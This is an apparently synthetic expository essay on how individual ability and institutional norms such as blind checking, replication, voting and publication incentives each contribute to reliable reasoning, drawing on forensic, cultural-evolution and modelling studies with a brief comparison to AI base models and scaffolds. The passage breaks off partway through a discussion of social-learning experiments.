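# Individual Ability and Institutional Norms in Reliable Reasoning, Human and Artificial

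## Individual ability, learned skill and institutional rules

Reliable reasoning mostly reaches true conclusions. People achieve it partly by observing, remembering and inferring as individuals, and partly by following shared rules. Scientists, for example, referee one another's papers, repeat one another's studies and criticise one another in public. Psychologists, anthropologists and historians of science have long disagreed about how much individual ability and shared rules each contribute. The disagreement now matters in practice because the builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can work on making a system more capable or on improving the checks around it.

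A small experiment with fingerprint examiners shows both contributions. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five examiners a print from a crime scene and a print from a suspect. The examiners had 17 years of experience on average, and each had declared the same pair a clear match in a real investigation about five years earlier. This time a colleague told each examiner, falsely, that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case, a mistake that led to the arrest of an innocent man. The examiners had consented months before to a covert test, so they took the request for normal work. They had unlimited time, their usual equipment, and instructions to ignore the story and judge only the prints.

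One of the five said "match" again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one found too little information to decide. Two outside examiners, who heard no story, independently confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

The sample was only five people, the story was a very strong influence, and nobody retested the same examiners without it, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency, though that probably doesn't explain the whole result. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), which tested examiners and then retested them months later, puts the rate of missed matches at 8.8%. At that rate, five examiners would produce three or more misses about 0.6% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the prints differed between the studies. The examiners plainly had the skill to get the answer right, and telling them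 to disregard the story did not protect most of them. A laboratory rule that kept such stories from examiners would not have relied on their willpower. But one examiner was not swayed even without such a rule, and Dror and colleagues recommend better selection and training alongside better procedures.

So how much of the reliability of human conclusions comes from the people, and how much from the rules they work under?

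How well a rule works depends a good deal on its details. Many laboratories have a colleague verify an examiner's verdict, which is meant as an external check, a test of a conclusion by something other than the reasoner who produced it. Several experts verified the FBI's mistaken Madrid match, and all of them approved it. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms examiners, suggests one way this can happen. The odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the checker did not know the original verdict. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the effect was stronger when the original examiner outranked the checker. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the extra disagreement doesn't prove that the checkers were more accurate, but it does suggest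 that a checker who already knows the verdict is partly copying it.

Based on the fingerprint retest, a blind check by a second examiner would contradict an estimated 81% of missed matches and leave 19% standing. If the two examiners' misses were independent, only about 9% would stand, so examiners miss the same prints to some extent. When reasoners tend to make mistakes on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The paper also attributes part of the benefit of a second check to differences in ability. Some examiners miss far more matches than others, so a colleague picked at random will usually be better than the person who made the mistake. How well a rule requiring blind checks works therefore depends on the ability of the examiners who carry it out.

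### Capacity, skill and norm

The distinction between "the individual" and "the institution" leaves out a large middle ground of learned thinking skills, which are ways of reasoning that a person acquires from others and then uses alone. These skills fall between innate capacity and institutional norms. Innate capacity is what a reasoner can do by biological endowment, before any teaching. An institutional norm is a rule, shared and upheld by a community, about how people make, test, criticise or accept claims.

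A child who uses long division to divide 1,428 by 17 on paper may work alone, with nobody checking the answer, but relies on a method that other people invented. That method depends on place value (the 2 in 21 stands for twenty) and on a symbol for zero. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe in *What Makes Us Smart?* how long these tools took to develop. Many societies counted "1, 2, 3, many". The numerals now used almost everywhere developed largely in India and reached Europe through Persia and the Islamic world, and European elites resisted them, including zero.

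Whether long division counts as individual ability or culture depends on how ability is measured. Someone who tests what a person can do alone with a pencil will credit the individual, while someone who asks what the same person could do after a childhood without teachers will credit the culture. They can agree on every fact and still divide the credit in opposite ways. This disagreement matters more if much of thinking resembles long division. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* defends a view of this sort, on which people start with a mind much like a chimpanzee's, with small changes to attention, working memory, self-control and social tolerance, and develop reading, writing and mathematics through learning environments that people engineer. Theorists who believe in a richer biological endowment divide the credit differently.

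The same good practice can be a skill or a norm. A reader who habitually checks a study's sample size has a skill. A journal that sends back any paper without one upholds a norm, which still applies when the reader is tired or likes the result. Some norms work without teaching anyone anything. Henrich and Muthukrishna mention that the Great Sanhedrin of ancient Israel and the Canadian Supreme Court had their lowest-ranking members give their views first. This rule keeps senior judges' opinions from influencing those of their juniors, though it makes no judge cleverer. Open discussion may also improve reasoning without improving individual ability, since groups solve the selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, far more often than people working alone.

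### What reliability measures

Reliability is the share of accepted conclusions that are true, for a given kind of question. A 2023 test shows why it matters which conclusions are accepted and what kind of question is asked. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories, sent firearms examiners one known bullet and four others to compare with it. None of the four came from the gun that fired the known bullet, and one was so different that almost everyone excluded it. Scurich and Albright's counts for the other three add up to 272 correct exclusions, 161 false matches and 407 "inconclusive" answers.

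Of the examiners' 433 definite conclusions, 63% were true, and that is their reliability on this test. The company also scored "inconclusive" as correct, which raises the figure to 81%. Counting every "inconclusive" as a failure lowers it to 32%. The three bullets included no true match, so none of these figures applies to ordinary casework, where some bullets do match.

Examiners can avoid errors by not reaching a conclusion, so caution can look like accuracy. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a Houston laboratory that slips mock cases into its examiners' normal work. Some examiners spotted the fakes, and according to a 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew a case was fake. The data come from a handful of people in one laboratory, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published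 it has opened an investigation. If the effect is real, though, announced tests make examiners look more reliable than they are in ordinary casework.

Reliability also differs from discovery, speed and creativity. A laboratory that announces 10 findings a year, 9 of them true, is more reliable than one that announces 100, 60 of them true (90% against 60%), but the second finds more than six times as many truths. Much of the evidence that Henrich and Muthukrishna assemble for the power of connected populations consists of patent counts, which measure new ideas but not how often the people who file patents are right.

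People also easily mistake consistency for reliability. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish coherence, meaning judgements that obey logic and the laws of probability, from correspondence, meaning judgements that agree with the facts. Reliability is a matter of correspondence. Perfectly accurate beliefs must be consistent, because the world is, but consistent beliefs can still be entirely false.

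### Why there may be no single share

Suppose that researchers could measure reliability with and without high ability, and with and without good norms, and found the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Poor norms | Good norms |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 20% | 40% |
| High ability | 30% | 80% |

Moving from the worst cell to the best raises reliability by 60 points, from 20% to 80%. The share of that gain credited to ability depends on whether ability or norms are added first. If ability comes first, it raises reliability from 20% to 30%, and norms add the other 50 points. If norms come first, they raise reliability from 20% to 40%, and ability adds the other 40 points. The same four numbers can therefore be used to credit norms with five sixths of the improvement or ability with two thirds of it.

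The shares depend on the order because part of the gain appears only when both ability and norms are present. Ability alone adds 10 points and norms alone add 20, which leaves 60 − 10 − 20 = 30 points for the combination. If the bottom right cell were 50%, that remainder would be zero and the shares would be the same in either order. Averaging over the two orders gives ability 25 points and norms 35. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but it splits the joint 30 points equally by convention, and no experiment could show that half of them came from ability.

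Shares also depend on who is in the sample. If everyone in a laboratory works blind, all the differences between examiners come from the examiners themselves. A survey of that laboratory would show no effect of blinding, even if the rule prevents many mistakes.

It seems better to ask more narrowly what changes when only the rules vary, and what changes when only the people vary. Both questions have answers, at least for a stated group of people, set of rules and kind of question. Dror and colleagues kept the examiners the same and changed what they heard about the case, which fills in roughly one row of the table. Filling in the other row would require testing less able examiners under the same two conditions.

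### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Researchers who study human evolution have a similar dispute about how one species came to live in nearly every habitat on land. According to the cognitive niche view, individual reasoning drives this success. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), develops the idea from earlier work by Tooby and DeVore. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which change only over many generations of natural selection. People reason about cause and effect, so they can devise a trap, or a way to remove the poison from a root, within a single lifetime. Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt, in which the hunters smoked the burrow, sealed the other exits and dug several holes without success. One of them then twirled a knotted vine down the tunnel while his companions listened at the surface for the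 knot, and they dug where they heard it.

Pinker says that the hunters inherited some of this know-how and improvised the rest. He treats intelligence, language and cooperation as traits that evolved together, each making the others more valuable. To explain science and mathematics, which no forager needed, he also hypothesizes that people can use metaphor to apply mental faculties that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract ones.

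Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply in *The cultural niche* that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult habitat. Their best-known case is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The crews were well equipped and had about two years to learn, but they all died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904 and survived with his crew, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had far more men to feed. The Polar Inuit of Greenland provide a better one, because the same population can be compared before and after it lost a skill. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks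 and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and went without for some 40 years until visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

Pinker agrees with Boyd and colleagues that people both reason and learn from one another. They disagree about whether somebody has to understand why a practice works. Pinker thinks people work things out and pass on what they have understood. Boyd and colleagues think good practices can build up with very little understanding, as people copy whoever seems successful, mix techniques from several sources and make small changes. They cite food taboos in Fiji that steer pregnant women away from toxic fish. The women share the taboos but give quite different explanations for them.

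Boyd and colleagues describe the drawbacks of copying. The tendency to copy that spreads a good bow design will also spread a false belief if the belief is common and not obviously harmful. In their simplest models, copying brings a population no benefit. Copiers avoid the effort of learning, so they multiply until so many people are copying other copiers that their information is out of date and they do no better than people who learn for themselves. Copying helps the population only if it also improves what there is to copy, for instance because people copy selectively or add improvements. The firearms checker who knows the original verdict is in much the same position as the copier, because agreement accumulates without any new information.

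Neither view settles the question about reliability. Both are explanations of survival, and the Fijian taboos show that a practice can protect people whose beliefs about it conflict. Inherited knowledge also consists mostly of skills rather than norms for testing claims. Henrich and Muthukrishna do extend the cultural view to courts, legislatures and science, arguing that human brilliance comes from sharing information over generations and "not from our innate brainpower". This is a claim about how much each factor contributes, and the invented table gives a reason to be wary of it. The case of Franklin's men shows that intelligence can be worth very little without the right inherited knowledge. It does not show that this knowledge would be worth much without intelligence, since a troop of chimpanzees could have wintered with the Netsilik for years without ever sewing a parka.

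### Base models and scaffolds

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which learn to predict what comes next from enormous amounts of text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The base model here means the trained model, including any further training. Engineers often use the term only for the model before that further training, but the wider sense suits a comparison with people. The scaffold is everything a developer places around the base model, including prompts, tools, loops and checking steps. A scaffold for writing software might run each program the base model produces, send back the error messages, and accept a program only when it passes the tests.

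The parallel with people is imperfect. A base model trained on human writing corresponds to innate capacity and learned skill combined. A scaffold can contain a simple reminder, such as "check the sample size", or something much closer to a norm, such as a rule against accepting untested programs. A second copy of the same base model, used to check the first, may well make the same errors. But engineers can make a comparison that students of human reasoning can't, and that nobody could have made with Franklin and Amundsen. They can test two base models under each of two scaffolds and so fill in all four cells of the table.

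## Mathematical models of checking and pooling

A modeler can easily fill in all four cells of such a table by setting how good each reasoner is and then changing only the rule. These models show how far a rule could raise or lower reliability while every individual stays the same. They can't show that a real laboratory or committee meets their assumptions, and their results often depend heavily on those assumptions.

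### Repeating a study

Suppose scientists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so the prior odds that a hypothesis is true are 0.1. Their studies have a power of 0.8, so a true hypothesis gives a positive result 80% of the time. The false positive rate is 0.05, so a false hypothesis gives a positive result 5% of the time. One round of studies then yields 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 80 of the 130 positive results, or about 62%, are correct.

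A second team of equal ability then repeats each of those 130 studies with new data. It confirms 64 of the 80 true findings and, on average, 2.5 of the 50 false ones, so 64 of the 66.5 findings that pass both tests, or about 96%, are true. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16, from 0.1 to 1.6 and then to 25.6. Requiring replication makes the accepted findings more reliable without any change in the scientists' ability, but it also discards 16 true findings.

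The second team helps much less if it repeats the first team's mistake. Suppose that a contaminated chemical caused all 50 false positives and that the second team buys from the same supplier. All 50 come out positive again, alongside 64 true findings, so 64 of the 114 positives, or 56%, are true. That is slightly worse than before the repeat, because the repeat removed some true findings and no false ones. If the chemical caused only half of the false positives, the figure would be about 71%, still far below 96%.

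Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, give a general formula for the probability that a finding is true, given any number of positive results out of any number of independent studies. It extends a calculation in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, where Ioannidis (2005) argued that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams study it. With ten teams testing the same hypothesis and the odds used above, a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result by luck. A community that accepts a claim once any of the ten teams reports success will be right only 20% of the time, compared with 90% if it waits for three successes.

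A norm of replication in a field of weak studies may achieve no more than one good study would. A positive result from a study with a power of 0.2 multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 4, so two such results multiply them by 16, the same as one positive result from a study with a power of 0.8.

These calculations treat hypotheses as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines. Moonesinghe and colleagues also leave out selective reporting. Ioannidis included a term for bias, but Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, object that his model weakens the evidence so severely that it partly assumes its pessimistic conclusion. The calculations also depend on the prior odds, which nobody knows for a real field. Measured replication rates alone can't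 establish these odds, since a low rate could come from improbable hypotheses, weak studies or bias.

### Voting

Replication checks one claim repeatedly, while a vote pools judgements that people have already formed. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. If an odd number *n* of people each choose the right one of two answers with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

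$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every vote in which a majority is right. For three people who are each right 60% of the time, it gives 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. As the group grows, the total approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below one half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* adds that no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors if members are equally accurate and better than chance, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

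The last column of the table below keeps each member's accuracy at 60% but no longer assumes that members always judge independently. On one question in ten, something misleads all members into giving the same wrong answer. On the other nine, they judge independently and each is right two thirds of the time (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6).

| Group size | 60% accurate, independent | 40% accurate, independent | 60% accurate, with a shared error |
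|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 90% |

Small groups do slightly better with the shared error, because it concentrates many of the individual mistakes on questions the group would get wrong anyway. Large groups do worse, and adding members cannot raise their accuracy above 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the general point that if the shared evidence is sometimes misleading, even an enormous group can be only as reliable as its evidence. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but they may still have heard the same lying witness.

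When members share errors, unanimity can be a bad sign. If eleven independent members who are each 60% accurate all agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. In the shared-error example, eleven members who all agree are wrong about 91% of the time. Members this fallible almost never all reach the right answer separately, so when they do agree, the shared error is usually the reason. The numbers are extreme because the members are so fallible, but Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about panels of AI models. They also show that disagreement needn't be alarming. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right.

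Copying can do more damage than a shared error. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model in which each member copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. If the leader is no more accurate than the members, the correlation between any two votes is π². For members who are 60% accurate, the guarantee that a large group will be right fails once π exceeds one sixth, when the correlation is still below 0.03. If members copy one time in five, only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the votes are right when the leader is wrong. Even a group of a million then makes every mistake its leader makes, so it is only as reliable as one person.

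The correlation between two votes is only 0.04 in that example and about 0.17 in the shared-error example, yet large groups reach 60% with the leader and 90% with the shared error. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes more generally that different kinds of dependence can produce the same pairwise correlations but very different majorities. So a measured correlation between the errors of two referees, or of two AI models, doesn't determine how reliable a large panel of them would be.

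Majority rule can also waste ability. If an expert who is right 90% of the time agrees to abide by a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the group will be right only 79% of the time. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer and that people decide by vote, and scientists usually settle their questions in other ways.

### Who hears about which results

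What scientists hear from colleagues also affects what they choose to investigate. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that looks more promising, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to give slight evidence that it is worse. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

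When the four share both results, this multiplies everyone's odds by (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. The most optimistic researcher drops from 66% to 46%. All four then work on the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Two unlucky results in a row occur 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only one of them, their estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have run another experiment.

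Zollman then ran 10,000 computer simulations of each network, in which agents start with random beliefs and update them using their own and their neighbours' results. Agents in a ring, where each sees the results of two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than agents who all saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six agents, sparser ones tended to be more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results misleads only part of the community, while someone elsewhere keeps testing the new treatment.

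This result, often called the Zollman effect, shows that fewer connections can help a community, but not that real communities should communicate less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the model's parameters and found that the benefit of fewer connections is not robust. They call reducing communication a "robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which simulates a community whose links change over time, reports a wrong consensus only in the complete network and only on the more difficult problems. The example of the four researchers shows why difficulty matters. If each experiment pointed the wrong way 10% of the time instead of 40%, both experiments would do so 1% of the time instead of 16%, and there would be little to gain from withholding results from anyone.

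The agents in these simulations also behave unusually well, since they report every result honestly and never cut ties with a colleague. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds a propagandist who passes a biased sample of the evidence to policy makers. It also notes that many philosophers think such models offer at best "how-possibly" information, showing how something could happen but not how often it does. Zollman's later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), gives no general answer to whether more connections help.

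### Credit for being first

Less communication can keep an unpopular approach alive, and selfishness may do so too. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how the distribution of credit affects which problems scientists choose. Science currently gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. According to Zollman's summary, Kitcher and Strevens concluded that this system is the best one for science's purposes.

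An invented example shows how this could help. Nine scientists face a problem with two rival approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being right, approach B has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance that neither is right. Everyone who works on the right approach will eventually solve the problem, and each of them is equally likely to solve it first.

If all nine choose the approach that is more likely to be right, they all choose A, and the community solves the problem 60% of the time. If there is a prize for the first solution, each of the nine people on A has a 6.7% chance of winning it, while the first person to move to B would have a 30% chance. People keep moving until six are on A and three are on B, where everybody has a 10% chance. The community now solves the problem 90% of the time, even though nobody knows more than before and three of them are working on an approach they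 think is probably wrong. A prize might have rescued the new treatment in the same way, because a researcher who gave it a 46% chance would have been the only one working on it.

The example shows only that the prize works better than having everyone choose the same approach. A director who assigned people to approaches could do as well, and Zollman notes that nobody has shown that honest truth-seekers couldn't divide the work by other means. The scientists must also know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed and how many others are working on it. The most generous assumption is that the prize goes only to correct solutions. If it goes to the first solution announced, before anyone has checked it, scientists gain by hurrying.

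### Rational people in unreliable groups, and the reverse

The "independence thesis" of Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks holds that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If they are right, advice that is good for an individual scientist may be bad for science as a whole.

The information cascade is the standard example of rational individuals forming an unreliable group. People each draw a few marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. In Zollman's version, the fourth person hears three people say "red", then draws two blue marbles and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. The first announcement is therefore enough to make red more likely,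 and the second makes it slightly more likely again. The fourth person rationally says "red", and by similar reasoning so does everyone afterwards.

The loss can be large. Suppose each person's private evidence is right 60% of the time, and people go with their own evidence when everything they know is evenly balanced. Once one answer leads by two announcements, everyone later follows it. The answer they settle on is right with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, however long the line. If 101 such people wrote down their answers before hearing anybody else's, the majority would be right 98% of the time. Yet it makes sense for each person to follow the crowd, since 69% is better than the 60% they would manage alone. According to Zollman, experiments have largely confirmed that groups waste information this way, although participants who stubbornly trust their own evidence sometimes help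 the people behind them.

Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, give an example of the reverse. In their model, each newcomer picks a random member of the previous generation and considers that person's belief. The better the belief fits the latest evidence, the more likely the newcomer is to adopt it. A newcomer who doesn't adopt it picks someone else. Suppose half of a generation accepts a claim, and a test comes out positive 60% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false. After one positive test, the ratio of acceptance to rejection in the next generation is 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.3, or 2 to 1, so two thirds accept the claim. After another positive test, 80% do. These proportions equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives for all the tests so far, although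 no single person has seen all of them.

Each member of this population reasons rather badly. When the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, the best policy is always to accept it, which is right 80% of the time. A member who accepts it with a probability of 80% is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But the majority gives the better answer, and the size of the minority shows how strong the evidence was. If everyone had picked the likelier answer, their answers would not show this.

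The proof requires an infinitely large population that reports its beliefs honestly. In an experiment designed to match the model, 600 people classified imaginary gems. The popularity of a classification reflected evidence from earlier generations, but it depended nearly four times as strongly on the most recent tests. The model shows that such a population is possible, but the participants formed only a weak version of one.

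### Rewards for publishing

None of the rules so far changed people's methods. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models what happens when rewards determine which methods survive. The model has 100 laboratories, none of which cheat. Each has an effort level between 1 and 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step one of the older laboratories closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

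In the model, laboratories publish more when they put less effort into their studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and statistical power stays at 0.8. A laboratory with an effort of 75 has a false positive rate of 0.05 and begins a study in about 62% of time steps. It publishes 0.078 findings per step, of which 64% are true. At the minimum effort of 1, the false positive rate is 0.67 and the laboratory begins a study at every step. It publishes 0.68 findings per step, nearly nine times as many, but only 12% are true. Since laboratories with more publications have more successors, effort falls over the generations to the minimum.

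Smaldino and McElreath then tested replication as a remedy, under conditions that heavily favoured it. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck. The top performers were among these lucky laboratories, and it was the top performers that founded new ones.

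In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. When laboratories could change how often they replicated studies, the original program ignored the change. The main conclusion still holds in the corrected version, but replication rises to nearly 100% of studies before falling again, because for a while quick, careless replications are the easiest way to publish.

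How far the conclusion applies to real science depends on how much scientists' careers depend on the number of papers they publish, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees also consider quality. They did not test the model across the full range of its parameters. Their real-world evidence comes from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24, with no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. This fits a system that doesn't reward rigour, but power stayed flat instead of declining as it does in the model.

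The model also suggests that if journals published negative results and gave them equal credit, the careless laboratory's advantage would shrink from nearly nine times as many papers to 1.6 times as many, because it would gain only from working faster. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, extended the model and found that publishing negative results or using a modified lottery to award research funds can slow the decline.

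## Experiments and field studies on cultural inheritance

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a research method spreads because it earns publications, whether or not anyone understands its effect on the results. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied a more useful version of this process, called cumulative cultural evolution, among people who make tools and solve puzzles. Derex (2026) defines it in *Cumulative Culture* as a process in which cultural traits improve as innovations gradually accumulate across individuals and generations.

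The main laboratory method is the transmission chain, in which each participant receives material from the previous participant and passes material on to the next. A generation can last as little as twenty minutes. The experimenter controls exactly what passes between participants, and can therefore test separately whether a practice improves and whether the people who use it understand it any better.

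### The wheel experiments

Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two other colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in Lille, France, and published it in 2019. *The cultural niche*, which Boyd co-wrote, claims that technology can improve without anyone understanding why it works, and the experiment tested this claim. Students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. Seventy students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. The students earned money for the next person's wheels as well as their own, so they had a reason to pass on good settings.

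The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Placing the top and right-hand weights further out than the others puts the centre of mass high and towards the downhill side, which gives the wheel a faster start. But moving a weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise.

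Average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing about 70% of the gap to the maximum of about 154. The descent took roughly 25 seconds instead of 29. After their five attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so measured understanding did not improve. The students still had some sound intuitions about what would make the wheel accelerate, since they tended to put the centre of mass on the helpful side.

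Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. They improved at about the same rate, and their understanding barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the moment of inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one about both, and 18 one about neither. An exploratory analysis found that a theory about one property raised scores on questions about that property and lowered scores on questions about the other. Inherited theories also narrowed what students tried. Those who read that the weights belong near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how an unbalanced one would perform. The gains and losses cancelled out because only two properties mattered. A half-right theory might do more harm with a bow, where many more properties interact.

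Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and found that understanding did rise along with speed. They had noticed that the Lille test offered three answers for each pair, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and that the last was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's own account of the project, explains their worry that students expected all three answers to come up equally often and so chose "no difference" about a third of the time. The Lyon researchers wrote new tests with 24 questions and four possible answers, none of them "no difference".

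Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran 18 chains with 90 people in Gothenburg. They also dropped the option, which left two answers. The wheels again got faster. Test scores rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. Written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. The researchers conclude that the test measures the wrong thing, because participants practise building wheels and then must compare pictures of them.

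Guessing alone earns a different score on each test, so the raw scores are not comparable.

| Version | Answers offered | Average score from guessing | Understanding across generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | Three, including "no difference" | 3.3 out of 10 | Flat at about 4.5 |
| Lyon | Four | 6 out of 24 | Rose |
| Gothenburg | Two | 5 out of 10 | Test scores rose slightly, written theories improved |

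Random guessing doesn't explain the flat scores in Lille. With three options, someone who knows two answers out of ten and guesses the rest will average 4.7, and someone who knows four will average 6, so a gain in knowledge should have raised the scores. The safe option is a bigger problem if people with a weak but correct hunch chose it, because their partial understanding then earned no points.

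The later results also have more than one possible explanation. Speed and understanding may rise together because understanding helps people build fast wheels, or because people who inherit a fast wheel learn from it. Högberg and colleagues also checked their results as they came in and stopped recruiting when extra participants no longer changed them, which makes the strength of their statistical evidence harder to judge.

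### A task with nothing to understand

All three experiments measured understanding without controlling it. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning* (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, 2026) varied how much there was to understand. Its two online experiments put 900 people in chains of five. Some chains worked on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders with no mention of a wheel, and the computer paid them whatever the matching wheel would have earned. For the rest, the computer shuffled the payments among the 20,736 settings. Within a chain, a setting always paid the same amount, but that amount gave no clue to what similar settings would pay.

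Earnings rose even in the shuffled chains. In the first experiment, where each attempt could earn up to 40 pence, earnings per attempt grew by about 1.3 pence with each generation in these chains and by about 1.6 pence in the chains whose sliders followed the wheel's physics. People in the shuffled chains had no principle to work out, so they could only find good settings by chance and pass them on.

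Participants whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled payments. Part of this advantage was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. In the second experiment, the researchers made one weight twice as heavy and asked for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom, so symmetry no longer helped. The advantage shrank to about 4 pence and came mainly from the first three generations. A rough idea of what works seems to help most when there is a lot of room for improvement. Later, when nearly every change makes the wheel worse, it is too crude to identify the few changes that would help.

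Watching the wheel roll had no detectable benefit in either experiment. People who knew they had a wheel started with more sensible settings, but those with unlabelled sliders reached similar settings by adjusting them in response to the payments.

### Learning from whoever did best

A chain of five people with five attempts each makes 25 attempts in all, and one person with 25 attempts might do just as well. The Lille experiment did not test this.

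Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, compared chains of people with individuals who practiced alone. Participants had five minutes to build a basket from everyday materials and carry as much rice in it as they could. Ten people each made six baskets alone. In thirty chains of six, each person made one basket. Depending on the chain, newcomers could inspect earlier baskets, watch someone build one, or get advice from someone who had already built one. The lone builders improved about as much as the chains, although teaching made the baskets sturdier. Excluding the first basket in each series, 1 of 50 baskets broke in the teaching chains, compared with 15 of 50 among the lone builders. The teaching chains also produced six of the ten best final baskets. But for a problem one person can learn by practice, these results give little reason to think that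 learning from predecessors works better than practicing alone.

The case for inheritance is stronger when the best method is hard to invent. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, had 3,450 people work on a sorting puzzle. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order and could compare two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants who needed fewer comparisons scored higher.

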